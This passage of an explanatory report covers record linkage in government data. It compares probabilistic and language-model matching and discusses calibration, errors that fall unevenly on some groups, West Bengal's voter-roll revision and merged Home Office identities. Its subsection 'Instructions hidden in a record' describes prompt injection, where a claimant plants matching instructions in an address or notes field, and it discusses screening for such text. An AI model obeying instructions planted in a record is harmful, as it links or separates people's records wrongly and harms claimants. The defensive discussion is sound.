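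F1 weights false matches and missed matches equally, so it can hide differences that matter in casework. Another program in the comparison, fuzzylink, uses a commercial model, GPT-5.2, to label some of the pairs and then trains an ordinary statistical classifier on those labels. Its F1 on the voters who moved was 97.1, close to fastLink's 96.7. But 0.2% of fuzzylink's links were wrong, compared with 2.7% of fastLink's. At those rates, a million links would include 2,000 false matches from fuzzylink or 27,000 from fastLink.

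### People who are not in the file

In the test in the second row, Dasanaike removed the true records of one in five voters. Offices often look for people who have no record in the other list, for instance when they check benefit claimants against a register of deaths. The right answer for these people is no link, because any link gives them somebody else's record.

Of the 400 absent voters, EnsembleLink linked 26 (6.5%) to a stranger, compared with 8.8% for Splink, 1.8% for fastLink and 1.0% for fuzzylink. The three methods in the table have similar F1 scores, but fastLink made far fewer of the errors that a benefit office would fear most than the other two did.

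These figures also depend on a labelled sample, which Dasanaike used to choose each method's cutoff. Without one, EnsembleLink can accept any link that the rerankers give a probability of at least 50%. Its F1 then fell from 96.1 to 89.2, mostly because it linked too many people who had no true match. With a similar rule, Splink scored 93.5 and fastLink 95.1. EnsembleLink probably did worse because its rerankers compare only two records at a time, so they can't account for how many John Does born in 1971 the file contains. The Fellegi–Sunter method, by contrast, estimates from the files how often records of different people agree by chance.

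When every voter did have a record, EnsembleLink's first choice was wrong for about 45 of the 2,000 voters. The search missed the true record in only three cases. In 42 others, the true record was among the candidates but a wrong one ranked higher, and in one more, two records tied. A clerk who saw the candidates could therefore have corrected nearly all the errors, if the records held enough detail to tell them apart. The search failed more often on names in different languages, missing the true record for 1,417 of 18,000.

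### Sending only the doubtful pairs to a model

Hanan Ather of Statistics Canada presented the third design, *LLM-Assisted Record Linkage*, at the World Statistics Congress in October 2025. Fellegi–Sunter scoring with two thresholds settles the clear pairs, as usual. Only the pairs that score between the thresholds, which would normally go to clerks, go to a language model on the office's own computers. The model is asked whether the two records refer to the same entity.

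The software doesn't simply accept the model's answer. It combines the answer with the probability that the pair already had, using Bayes' rule. To do this the office needs two rates, which it can estimate from labelled pairs: how often the model answers "yes" to true matches (call it a), and how often it answers "yes" to pairs that don't match (call it b). Then:

- after a "yes", new odds = old odds × a / b
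- after a "no", new odds = old odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

The model's answer can be treated as one more field in probabilistic linkage, with a and b in place of m and u. Suppose the model says "yes" to 90% of true matches (a) and 15% of non-matches (b). A "yes" then multiplies the odds of a match by 6, and a "no" divides them by 8.5. A pair that starts at 60% rises to 90% after a "yes" and falls to 15% after a "no". With the study's thresholds of 35% and 85%, either answer decides the pair without a clerk. A pair that starts at 37% rises only to 78% after a "yes", so it still goes to a clerk. This protects against a model that is confidently wrong about a weak pair.

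Ather tested the method on 1,000 pairs of Canadian business records. Half were matches, and each non-match paired a business with the most similar business known to be different. The best of three small Llama models reached an F1 of 87%. It scored higher than the usual spelling measures but took three hours on an ordinary processor, while they took seconds. After the update, the share of pairs in the doubtful range fell from 44.8% to 21.5%, which would roughly halve the clerks' work. The model made more errors on the pairs that started closest to 50%, which are the pairs where help would be most useful.

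One reason to expect less from this on a population register is that half the test pairs were matches. In the earlier example with two files of a million people, the doubtful band held 92,000 true pairs and 792,000 false ones. With the same a and b, the model would answer "yes" to about 202,000 of these, and only 41% of them would be true matches. It could remove most of the false pairs, but it would also reject about 9,000 true ones, and clerks would still have to check every "yes". Even so, a model as fast as the one in Missouri would get through the whole band in about a week, while clerks who needed 15 minutes a pair would take more than a hundred working years.

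The second problem is that the model's answer is not independent of the Fellegi–Sunter score, because both use the same names. The combined probability will therefore often be too extreme, as it was for the twins. An office can reduce this problem by estimating a and b only from pairs inside the doubtful band.

### How far to trust the stated probability

Thresholds, doubtful bands and cost calculations all require well-calibrated match probabilities. A method is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the pairs to which it gives a probability of 80% really are matches. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups pairs by stated probability and averages the gap between the stated probability and the true share of matches in each group, giving larger groups more weight.

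In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) measured how well the probabilities from RoBERTa, an older language model, matched its actual accuracy. They fine-tuned it on pairs of products, academic papers, songs and companies. The average error was small, between 0.4 and 5.5 percentage points. But the model gave nearly every pair a probability close to 0 or 1, even on the company data, where its F1 was only 83%. The few pairs in between hardly affected the average, and their probabilities could be almost meaningless. In the worst group of product pairs, the probability was off by 93 points. A linkage system that sends only middling probabilities to clerks would send very few of this model's pairs, and many of its errors would skip review because their probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

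Temperature scaling, a common correction, adjusts all of a model's probabilities by a single factor that the researcher chooses using labelled data. It cut the average error by up to 24%, but the probabilities for the worst group of product pairs were still off by 85 points.

On the North Carolina voters, the older methods' probabilities needed little correction. According to Dasanaike, they were off by an average of 1 point for Splink and 2 for fastLink, compared with 7 for fuzzylink. With names in different languages, fuzzylink's average error rose to 25 points, and in the opposite direction, with links more accurate than its probabilities suggested. EnsembleLink only ranks its links from most to least certain, but the ranking separated right from wrong links about as well as Splink's probabilities did. Turning the ranking into probabilities takes a labelled sample. With one, every method's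 average error fell to a point or less.

### Answers that change with the prompt or the model

Unlike a fixed rule, a system built on a language model can change its results when someone rewords the prompt, and small tests may not reveal the damage. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to match products in two shops' catalogues. Its F1 score was 94.8%, about the same as that of a rule that counted shared words. Many of its errors came from giving too little weight to identical model numbers, so Shrestha changed the prompt to give them priority. On 67 pairs the model had got wrong and 50 others, the new prompt fixed 28 errors and introduced one. On all 2,194 pairs, it lowered F1 to 91.4%, because the model now missed many more true matches.

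Examples in the prompt can also distort the results. Beheshti and colleagues tried including a few sample pairs with their cancer records but dropped them because they influenced the models' decisions too much. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, made 98 errors on 2,736 patient pairs and took 26 hours, while Llama-3.3-70B made 50 errors and took half an hour. In Dasanaike's tests of guessing ethnicity from names, more reasoning cut one model's accuracy from 73% to 33%.

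Randomness from one run to the next is a smaller problem, at least on easy data. When Shrestha gave the model 200 product pairs five times each, at a setting that allows some variation, it gave the same answer every time for 99% of them. Offices need to control the version of the model. An office can keep a downloaded model unchanged for years, but a company can alter or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. The office would then have to test its linkage again on a labelled sample before relying on the new version.

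### Contradictions among three records

A model that judges each pair separately, without its other answers as input, can link record A to B and B to C but reject the link between A and C. Probabilistic linkage produces the same kind of contradiction with Marta's entries, but it calculates every score with one fixed formula, so the contradictions are easier to trace.

How often language models contradict themselves over citizen records is unclear. The closest measurement is of models that grade summaries of documents. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that 0.8% to 4.1% of their judgements on sets of three summaries were inconsistent. Most documents produced no contradictions, and those that occurred were concentrated where the summaries differed only subtly. If the same holds for linkage, contradictions would cluster around similar records, such as those of twins, or of fathers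 and sons with the same name.

When a model's links contradict each other, the damage depends on how the software resolves the contradictions. Shah and colleagues follow the common practice of treating every chain of links as one person. One false link between two people with three records each then creates nine false pairs. *TransClean* (2025) instead finds false matches by looking for groups in which the model's links imply a match that the model rejects. The more files an office links, the more such contradictions there are to find. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) explores another remedy, showing the model a whole group of records and asking it to sort them by person. The links within a group are then consistent, though they can still be wrong.

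### Knowledge from outside the record

When EnsembleLink matched "Airlines for America" to "Air Transport Association of America", the records contained no evidence for the link. The reranker had learned from its training text that the organisation changed its name. Such knowledge helps with well-known organisations, but most private citizens barely appear in that text. For them, a model has learned only general patterns in which names go together, and may accept a link because it looks plausible. Shrestha found a similar problem with manufacturers. GPT-4o-mini recognised Zone Labs as the maker of ZoneAlarm, which a simple text rule missed, but it often accepted a wrong manufacturer when the name was obscure.

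Dasanaike's automated check of links had the same limit. An AI agent with web access examined 100 links between names in different languages. When it reached a verdict, it was right more than nine times in ten, but it reached none for about a third of the links, mostly because the name was obscure or several people or places shared it. Many names on a population register are also obscure or shared.

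If a model links two people because of something in its training text, a clerk also has no field in the record to check. With a probabilistic link, by contrast, the clerk can see that the birth date added 14.6 to the score and the address subtracted 1.7.

### Instructions hidden in a record

A language model receives the question and the records as one stream of text, so it may treat words inside a record as part of its instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A claimant could write in an address or notes field that the record matches another one, or that it matches none, and a model judging the pair might comply. Older software would treat the sentence as an odd address and score it as a disagreement. EnsembleLink is less exposed than a chatbot-style model because its rerankers output only a score, but such text could still shift that score. None of the linkage tests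 described here planted such text in a record, so they don't show how often it would work.

Simple checks before linkage could catch some text that doesn't belong in a record, including instructions to a model. The US National Center for Health Statistics has tested ways to find entries in name fields that aren't names, such as "pilot study". Golden (2026) reports in *NCHS Data Linkage Program* that staff mixed 166 such entries with 9,949 randomly generated names. A rule based on the number of words and characters caught 98% of the entries and flagged 6% of all records for review. GPT-3.5, by then an old model, caught 92% and flagged slightly more records. An instruction to a model is usually longer than a name, so the same rule would probably catch one in a name field. It wouldn't work for caseworkers' notes, where full sentences are normal.

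## Which people are wrongly linked or missed

The error rate of a linkage method is an average over everyone in the file. Software that finds 97% of all true links may find nearly all of them for people who have never changed their name or address, but miss one in ten for people in remote towns. Errors are most common when a person's details change, when many people have the same details, or when an office records them badly. Most of the evidence on this concerns fixed rules and probabilistic linkage, not language models.

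### Why some people are harder to link

Differences in a person's details between files lead to missed matches. Many women change their surnames when they marry, and young children often move house. Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017) found in *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* that 55% of children in the NHS's central patient database had at least two postcodes in their first year of life, and 19% had four or more by the age of five or six. Names from another script often have no fixed English spelling, so the same Bengali surname can appear as Roy in one file and Ray in another.

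Details that many people share lead to false matches. Randall, Brown and colleagues point out in *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error* (2018) that a very large proportion of Vietnamese women have the middle name Thi, so sharing it is weak evidence that two records belong to the same woman. A surname can also be rare nationally but common in one valley. If one person in 1,000 has it nationally and one in 20 has it locally, software that uses the national figure overstates the evidence from a shared surname 50-fold when comparing two locals. Similarly, when two people both have 1 January as a placeholder birth date, the software overstates the evidence from the shared date about 365-fold.

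### Children in intensive care

England's health service has used fixed rules to decide which hospital admissions belong to the same patient. The rules joined two admissions if the sex and birth date agreed and at least one of these conditions also held:

- the NHS numbers agreed;
- the hospital, the patient's number at that hospital and the postcode agreed;
- the postcodes agreed and the NHS numbers did not conflict.

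In *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data*, Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) ran these rules on 166,406 admissions of people under 20 to children's intensive care units in England, Scotland and Wales. Their gold sample used the patient identifiers that the units' audit network assigns by probabilistic matching and manual review.

The rules made 176 false matches, or 0.2% of the admissions that had no true match. They missed 3,609 true matches, or 4.1%. Their precision was 99.8% and their recall was 95.9%. Because missed matches were much more common than false ones, the measured readmission rate was 51.2% instead of 53.2%, a relative undercount of 3.8%.

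Errors were more common in some groups than in others. The table compares each group's odds of an error with those of White patients, after adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and other factors.

| Ethnic group | Odds of a false match | Odds of a missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Black | 4.1 times | 3.6 times |
| Other | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |

The figures in the false-match column are rough because they come from only 82 patients. For Black patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 9.4. The missed-match figures are more reliable. Children from the poorest areas had no more errors than those from the richest, and their odds of a missed match were about a fifth lower. A missing postcode roughly tripled the odds of a missed match.

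Hagger-Johnson and colleagues suggest that front-line staff may be unfamiliar with some naming conventions. The rules don't compare names, so a misspelt name could cause an error only indirectly, for example by preventing a receptionist from finding the child's NHS number. The audit network did compare names when it assigned its identifier, so a few of the apparent errors could be the network's mistakes.

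In 840 of the missed matches, both records came from the same hospital and had the same hospital patient number, but the postcode differed or was missing. The rules required a matching postcode, so a child who moved house between two stays could be recorded as two children. Accepting the hospital's number without the postcode would have reduced missed matches with little effect on false ones, according to Hagger-Johnson and colleagues. Most of the false matches involved a missing NHS number, usually with the same sex, birth date and postcode. Same-sex twins share all three, so they probably account for many of these.

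### How the pattern changes from file to file

The same groups don't always have the most errors. Randall and colleagues deduplicated four Australian health datasets with one probabilistic method and compared the results with high-quality links that specialist units had already made. Overall, precision was between 98.6% and 99.4%, and recall was between 97.1% and 98.8%.

People born since 1980 had lower precision and recall than people born before 1950 in all four datasets, by about one percentage point on average. People in remote areas had lower recall than city dwellers in three of the four. The gap was widest in Western Australia's hospital records, where recall was 89.6% for remote areas and 96.3% for major cities. Randall and colleagues list possible causes: small hospitals with fewer resources, transfers to larger hospitals where staff record a patient's details a second time, and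 a larger share of Indigenous people, whom earlier studies had found harder to link.

In Western Australia, linkage was generally worse for poorer patients, but in New South Wales hospital records it was worse for richer ones, probably because private hospitals shared their records without names. Nobody could have predicted this from the patients themselves, so an office can learn little about one register from a fairness test on another.

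Randall and colleagues also criticise the usual way of studying these differences, which is to link two files and compare the people whose records were matched with those whose records were not. An unlinked record may have no true match. In one American study, many of the surgical patients whom researchers could not link to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, weren't covered by it. Counting every unlinked patient as a missed match would make the method look biased against people without Medicare. Comparing linked with unlinked records also doesn't detect false matches.

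### The revision of West Bengal's voter roll

Election officials in the Indian state of West Bengal treated missing and imperfect links as reasons to doubt a voter. In late 2025 the Election Commission of India began a "Special Intensive Revision" of the state's voter roll, which it said would remove duplicate and dead voters and record migration. Voters who could show that they or a relative had been on the 2002 roll did not have to prove their eligibility with documents. Officials called this link "mapping", and about 3.2 million voters had no such link.

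The 2002 roll was mostly in Bengali and on paper. According to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, the Commission digitised the old lists, computers translated them into English, and software compared the result with what voters had written on their forms. The software flagged a voter if the relative's name did not match, or if the family looked implausible. By mid-December it had flagged 13.1 million people, 17% of the electorate, the group reports. These voters had a link to the 2002 roll, but the link had what the Commission called a "logical discrepancy".

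News On AIR, the state broadcaster's news service, published the official counts in *Massive Irregularities Found in 2002 West Bengal Voter List During SIR* (2025).

| Reason for the flag | Voters |
|---|---|
| Father's name wrong or mismatched | 8.50 million |
| More than six children linked to one parent | 2.42 million |
| Registered as new although over 45 | 2.07 million |
| Gender information wrong | 1.35 million |
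| Parent less than 15 years older | 1.20 million |
| Parent more than 50 years older | 0.88 million |
| Grandparent less than 40 years older | 0.33 million |

The rows add up to 16.7 million, probably because some voters appear in more than one.

Many of the mismatches in fathers' names were missed matches, where both names belonged to the same man. Bhaumik reports in *Logical discrepancy* that the actor Manali Dey had to prove that her father Nitai was the Netai on the 2002 roll. A professor called Mukherjee received a notice because his father's surname was Mukhopadhyay, a longer form of the same name. The software also turned Xalxo, a common surname in the Oraon tribal community, into Khalkho, according to the Reporters' Collective. One voter in nine had a father's name that did not match. If most of those fathers were the right men, a probabilistic method would have estimated from the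 files that such disagreements are common, and each one would have divided the odds of a match by about nine. The Commission's rule instead treated every mismatch as suspicious.

False matches caused other flags. The software treated six men named Babar Ali Biswas on the 2002 roll as one person. Their combined number of children exceeded the limit, so the sons of one of them, including a state legislator, received notices. A misread digit could also cause a flag. The Commission flagged the economist Amartya Sen, a Nobel laureate, because his mother appeared to be less than 15 years older than he was. The Wire, an Indian news site, attributes this to a misreading of the Bengali numeral 4, which looks like an 8.

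The Wire found that districts with a larger share of Muslims had more flags for large families (a correlation of 0.80), and districts with more people from tribal communities had more flags for young parents (0.64). These correlations compare districts rather than individual voters, and they can't separate linkage errors from flags that correctly identified large families or child marriages. Whether the flag was correct or not, the voter had done nothing that would disqualify her.

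The missing links followed a different geographic pattern. In Muslim-majority Murshidabad and Malda, only 2.0% and 1.8% of voters were unlinked. The rate was nearly 10% in areas where the Matua live, a Hindu community with roots in what is now Bangladesh. Some of those voters may have had no relative on the 2002 roll, in which case better matching would not have helped them.

### The Commission, the Court and the outcome

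The Commission defended its flags before India's Supreme Court by citing two electors linked to more than 200 children each, and it called many such cases scientifically impossible, according to Kerala Law Academy (2026). It is fair to check those entries. But the six-child rule flagged over two million, while the Wire, citing the Commission's figures, counts only 8,682 people linked to more than ten voters.

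The Commission also told the Court that local officers signed each notice after "application of mind". Officers told the Reporters' Collective they were signing 4,000 to 5,000 a day, which leaves at most about seven seconds for each in an eight-hour day. In a letter of 29 December, the state's electoral office admitted "sporadic errors" in converting the 2002 rolls and let officials excuse unlinked voters whose names they could find on the paper copy.

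The judges criticized the method but did not stop it. According to Live Law's *West Bengal SIR* (2026), Justice Joymalya Bagchi noted that people had received notices because the common middle name "Kumar" was missing, and said the software might be casting "a much wider net". Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR* reports that the Chief Justice said genuine voters "cannot be left out" because of spelling variations, but thought withdrawing notices already issued might not be practical. The Court later had judicial officers decide the disputed cases.

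The roll published on 28 February 2026 listed about 6.0 million voters as under adjudication. In April, News On AIR's *EC releases full voter list under judicial review in West Bengal* (2026) reported that over 3.2 million of them were found eligible and nearly 2.7 million ineligible. International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls* (2026) reports that the Court ruled that excluded people could not vote in that month's state election while their appeals were pending, and that on 28 May it upheld the revision as constitutional. The revision removed about 9.1 million names in total, including those of dead and absent voters. Almost 62% of all deletions were of women, according to an analysis by the Sabar Institute, a research group in Kolkata, cited in Mohan's *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* (2026).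 We would expect this if surnames that change at marriage were a large part of the problem, but it doesn't prove that they were.

About 550,000 further names disappeared between the draft roll and the February one. Together with the 2.7 million, that makes about 3.2 million deletions. If all of them were correct and came from the December list of 13.1 million, the precision of the flags was about 25%, and otherwise it was lower. *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026) reports the Commission's argument in Court that the judicial officers had rejected 47% of the cases before them. However, those officers saw only the cases left after earlier checks.

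The appeals suggest that many of the rejections were wrong too. By 7 August, 75,443 decisions (91%) had put or kept a voter on the roll and 7,339 had gone the other way, according to Chatterjee, in *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far* (a lakh is 100,000). The share may not hold for the rest, because the tribunals could have started with the clearest cases. The appeals are also of two kinds, with about 2.2 million from excluded voters and 1.6 million challenging somebody else's inclusion, according to Jain (2026), in *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters*.

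The tribunals had decided 126,194 appeals by 21 September and had 3.7 million left, according to Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate* (2026). At that pace they would need about 15 years. On 23 November the Supreme Court told them to hear the excluded voters' appeals first and ordered the Commission to add tribunals, as Webindia123's *WB SIR* (2026) reports.

### What is known about AI in the revision

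The state's electoral office admitted that converting the old rolls into data files had produced errors. In November 2025 a senior official announced that the Commission would use AI to compare voters' photographs and find people registered in several places, according to ThePrint's *EC to use AI tools to detect fake, deceased voters*. The 13.1 million flags were based on names and family links, not photographs.

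The claim that AI translated the 2002 roll comes from the press and politicians. eNewsroom's *From Banerjee to 'Byneerjnzee'* reports that AI tools changed the surname of one voter's father from Banerjee to "Byneerjnzee". The Tribune's *AI-driven digitisation errors causing widespread hardship during SIR* describes a letter in which Mamata Banerjee, then the state's chief minister and an opponent of the revision, made a similar allegation. Mohan calls the flagging software "AI-based", but the known criteria, such as an age gap under 15 years, are fixed rules that need no AI. None of these accounts names the tools or mentions a language model. The Reporters' Collective asked the Commission whether it had tested the digitisation and received no answer.

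So West Bengal is good evidence of what happens when an office applies strict rules to badly converted text, but it is weak evidence about language models. A few months earlier, during the revision in the state of Bihar, the Commission told the Supreme Court that its software for finding duplicate voters had given results that varied in accuracy, and it did not use them.

### What a language model would change

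A language model would probably recognise Mukherjee and Mukhopadhyay as forms of one surname, and Md as short for Mohammed. That could remove many false alarms like those in West Bengal. It would not help distinguish the six men called Babar Ali Biswas, because their names are identical. Officials in West Bengal also mixed up the surnames Khatun, Begum and Bibi, according to a union leader whom Mohan interviewed. A model that treats the three as interchangeable will find more women's records, but it will also have more difficulty telling women apart.

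Dasanaike (2026) tested different forms of names, not different groups of people, but some forms are more common in certain groups. EnsembleLink handled swapped names and different alphabets well, which should help people whose family name comes first and people whose names are in another script. Women who change their names at marriage might gain nothing from switching from Splink to EnsembleLink, since Splink did better on replaced surnames.

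Small tests can also hide differences between groups. If a minority made up 5% of the 2,000 voters who had moved, it would have 100 voters and, at EnsembleLink's average error rate, about two errors. If the error rate were twice as high for the minority, there would be four or five, a difference that chance could easily produce. To detect such a difference reliably, an office would need to know who belongs to the minority and include many more of them in its gold sample than a random draw would.

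### Separate match weights for each group

Probabilistic linkage normally uses the same agreement rates, m and u, for everyone. If surnames or postcodes are less reliable for some groups, the obvious remedy is to estimate the rates separately for each group. Harron and colleagues tried this on 30,000 English hospital admissions of infants, children aged five or six, and young adults, which they could check against the NHS's central patient database. They calculated separate weights for each of 36 combinations of age, sex and ethnic group, and for each of 388 hospitals.

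Giving each group its own weights changes which pairs rank highest. For infants, whose hospital records often lack a postcode, agreement on sex and birth date alone scored higher than agreement on sex and postcode. For five- and six-year-olds, the order was reversed. Separate thresholds only move the cut-off within the same ranking, which may be why Randall and colleagues found almost no improvement when they gave each group its own threshold.

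Harron and colleagues then simulated linkage in which 30% of NHS numbers were missing or wrong and the true readmission rate was 8.8%. Ordinary weights gave an estimate of 7.4%, about 16% too low. Weights by age, sex and ethnicity gave 8.7%, and weights by hospital gave 8.8%. These results are probably too optimistic, because the simulated pairs came from the same records as the weights, and the 30,000 true pairs averaged only 77 for each of the 388 hospitals. Harron and colleagues also set the threshold to allow 1% false matches, which they could do only because they knew which pairs were true matches.

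The main objection to weights by ethnicity is that the office must record ethnicity, and many records lack it. It was missing for nearly a quarter of the intensive-care patients. Harron and colleagues found that birth-date errors were most frequent where ethnicity was blank, so the people with the worst records are often the ones without a group. An office can treat "missing" as a separate group, as Harron and colleagues did, but that mixes people whose records fail for different reasons. Guessing ethnicity from names would put about one person in six in the wrong group, judging by Dasanaike's best result on US voters. Collecting ethnicity for linkage also gives the office sensitive data that it could use for other purposes, and a minority under suspicion, like the Muslims of Murshidabad, has reason to fear that.

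Setting weights by ethnicity also leads to different decisions on the same evidence. In Harron and colleagues' figures, two records that agree on sex and postcode but not on birth date get a weight of 8.8 for a White patient and 10.9 for a patient of mixed ethnicity, which is more than four times the odds of a match. With a threshold of 10, the software would link the second patient's records but not the first's. This makes the totals used for a readmission rate more accurate for both groups. But an office deciding a benefit claim would have to explain to the claimant that it linked her records partly because of her ethnicity.

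Setting weights by hospital avoids most of this, and it did at least as well in the simulation. It requires only the name of the office that created the record, which is usually available. It also addresses a cause that an administration can fix, such as a hospital that leaves out postcodes. It would help less with a group whose records are equally bad everywhere, such as women who have changed their surnames.

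## Merging duplicates and rewriting entries

An office can withdraw a link between two records, but merging replaces the records and rewriting replaces an entry's text. Either can destroy the evidence staff need to correct a mistake. The best-documented merge failures, in Britain's immigration and health records, come from clerks and conventional matching, not language models. The evidence on rewriting concerns AI tools but comes mostly from interviews.

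### From linked pairs to one record

A merge starts from pairs of records that software or a clerk has judged to match. The software groups these pairs into clusters, each of which should hold all the records of one person. It then chooses which values to keep for each cluster and writes them to a merged record. Finally, it deletes the old records or turns them into redirects, which only point to the merged one.

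Most programs build clusters by following chains: if A matches B and B matches C, all three go together. Suppose Marta Nowak's father and elder sister still live at her old address, and one file holds these entries:

| Record | Name | Date of birth | Address | Last updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jan Nowak | 12 May 1951, from his passport | 14 Mill Lane | 2012 |
| B | J. Nowak | blank | 14 Mill Lane | 2018 |
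| C | Julia Nowak | 3 September 1979 | 14 Mill Lane | 2024 |

With the illustrative weights from probabilistic linkage, the rare surname and the address give A and B a match probability of 99.7%, even if the shared initial is given no weight. B and C get the same probability. A and C, compared directly, get about 3%, because their forenames and birth dates differ. Record B can belong to only one of the two people, so at least one of the high-probability links is false. A program that merges all records connected by a chain of links will still combine the father's and daughter's records.

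A stricter program could require every record in a cluster to match every other. That would keep Jan and Julia apart, but it would also split Marta's records, since her tax and benefit entries each match her health entries but not each other.

Another option is to match each record to a reference list of people instead of to other records. Stone compares the two designs in *Which people are most affected by changes to data linkage methodology?*, using 979 million English hospital records. One design sorts hospital records into clusters using the fixed rules that Hagger-Johnson and colleagues tested on children in intensive care. The other, the NHS's Master Person Service, links each record to at most one identity. According to BHF Data Science Centre's *Patient IDs*, the service scores a record against the NHS's central patient database, then tries records it could not match earlier, and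 issues a one-time identifier if both searches fail. With this design, a mistake puts one record under the wrong patient without joining two patients' whole histories. But this works only if the reference list has exactly one entry for each person.

Merging long chains of records requires very accurate links. If 99.5% of links are correct and errors are independent, a cluster of five records joined by four links is entirely correct only about 98% of the time.

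### Choosing the surviving values

Offices make this choice with survivorship rules, usually field by field. Instead of the newest value, an office might prefer the most complete, the most frequent or the one from the most trusted source. For the Nowaks, the newest forename is Julia, while the best-documented birth date comes from Jan's passport. The merged record therefore describes a 75-year-old Julia Nowak, born on 12 May 1951, who does not exist. The record would pass every validity check, and a pension office might find her eligible.

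A language model that drafts the merged record can also produce a date that none of the sources contains, because it writes new text. A survivorship rule can only pick from values the office already holds. Software can easily catch such errors by rejecting any merged value that does not appear in one of the original records. This check would not catch Julia's birth date, which is a real date from the wrong person's entry.

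### Why a false merge is hard to undo

When an office stores its links in a separate table, it can undo a false link by deleting a row. If it instead mistakenly merges the records of two people, Jan and Julia, Jan's forename is lost and later entries for either person go on the same record. If each of them generates 20 entries a year and nobody notices for three years, staff have to sort 120 entries by person. A backup can restore the two original records, but it can't separate the entries added afterwards.

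Other systems may also copy the mistake. NHS Digital's *Confusion case study 2* describes newborn twins whose details were wrong in the central database. When their hospital synchronised its patient system with that database, the errors overwrote the hospital's data. One twin came to the emergency department at six weeks old, and staff booked the baby in under the other twin's NHS number, so the doctor saw the wrong child's clinical information. The doctor had treated the twins before and noticed in time. The hospital's blood screening system was not connected to the central database, so it still held the correct data and helped to confirm the error.

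A reversible design leaves every source record untouched. A separate table lists which source records belong to which person, with the date and reason for each link, and software assembles the combined record whenever someone asks for it. Three details determine whether the office can really reverse a mistake:

- New entries need to carry the identifiers that the person gave at the time, so that staff can tell whose they are after a split.
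- The table needs to store decisions that two records belong to different people, or the next matching run may join them again.
- Other offices that copied the link need to hear that it has gone.

Because a merge can be irreversible, it also needs a higher threshold than a link. An office should act only when the match probability exceeds F/(F+M), where F is the harm of a false match and M is the harm of a missed one. If it considers a false link ten times as bad as a missed one, it should link records above 91%. If a false merge is a thousand times as bad as a missed match, it should merge them only above 99.9%. Between those two figures, it can link the records without merging them.

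### The Home Office's merged identities

The UK Home Office keeps people's immigration identities in a database called the Person Centric Data Platform. In an answer to the House of Lords, a minister described a fault in which a single "identity island" contains data from two or more people (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Southwark asks about errors in immigration data systems*, 2024).

The Guardian reported in March 2024 that the problem affected more than 76,000 people. Biometric Update's *UK struggles with biometric border crossing software* traces the number to leaked documents, which showed that a tool for finding merged identities had flagged more than 38,000 errors. Each error involved at least two people, so 76,000 is a minimum for the errors flagged by then. The ministers' figure of 46,000 that spring counted records instead, and staff had resolved over 13,000 of them. At least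 92,000 people were affected if each of the 46,000 records mixes two people, but the total is lower than the newspaper's if each belongs to one person. The ministers' answers don't make clear which is right, although Pursglove had been asked how many people were affected.

By March 2026 the number had apparently fallen by at least four-fifths, if the two counts measure the same thing. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Migration & Citizenship* (2026) summarises a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, in which the minister put the share of possibly mixed identities at under 0.004% of more than 220 million records, or fewer than about 8,800. The minister attributed most cases to human error or to people having similar biometric data, such as photographs.

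The fault was older than the database change of January 2024. The Home Office had already reported a data breach involving the immigration database to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which opened an investigation on 31 August 2023, according to its reply to a freedom of information request (ICO, 2024). The ICO closed the case on 16 April 2024 with no further action. The day before, the minister had told the Lords that about two-thirds of the known cases were still waiting. The January change harmed thousands of people, which the leaked documents, according to Garden Court Chambers, attributed to errors already in the data.

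Corrections to records have not always lasted. The Home Office now issues proof of immigration status only as an online "eVisa". Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* reports that the system works out a person's status from dozens of databases each time. As in a reversible design, the combined record exists only on request, but this also means that a person's status can change without anyone editing it. Civil Service World's *Users report Home Office system providing wrong person's immigration details* describes three cases reported by the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, in which people entered their own document details and saw a stranger's status. In some of these cases the correct status had been available earlier, and the Home Office seems to have had to correct the record more than once.

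Twins remain a particular problem. In August 2026 a UK resident, Nadia Webb, could not board her flight home from Spain because the eVisa system had confused her with her twin sister, according to Sky TG24's *Visto elettronico, scambiata per la gemella resta bloccata in Spagna* (2026). The helpline then sent her sister the confirmation that it had fixed the problem. The Home Office called the case extremely rare and said that over ten million people use eVisas.

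The published counts are a poor guide to how rare such cases are. the3million's *eVisa Problems* (2026) adds up the Home Office's monthly figures to 64,778 corrected errors between September 2025 and May 2026. That total covers every kind of fault reported through one web form, not just mixed identities, and excludes errors that nobody reported or that the Home Office had yet to correct. The effect of an error on the person is clearer. In *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026), the Administrative Court upheld the policy of issuing only electronic proof, but accepted that mistakes cause "real hardship", affecting people's ability to work, rent a home or open a bank account.

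A system that leaves source records with their owners needs a way for users to report errors to those owners. The Home Office had not set one up when its border watch list system, Helios, replaced an older system in October 2024, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026). A dedicated team had previously corrected errors in real time. Helios users could not amend a record and had to ask the owner of the original data, but the department told staff to leave personal information out of their reports. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, and by March 2026 it had received more than 6,500 reports and removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

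### How the NHS joins and separates patients

The NHS calls it a duplicate when one patient has more than one NHS number, and a confusion when two or more patients share the same number. Primary Care Support England (PCSE), which handles registration paperwork for general practices, deals with both.

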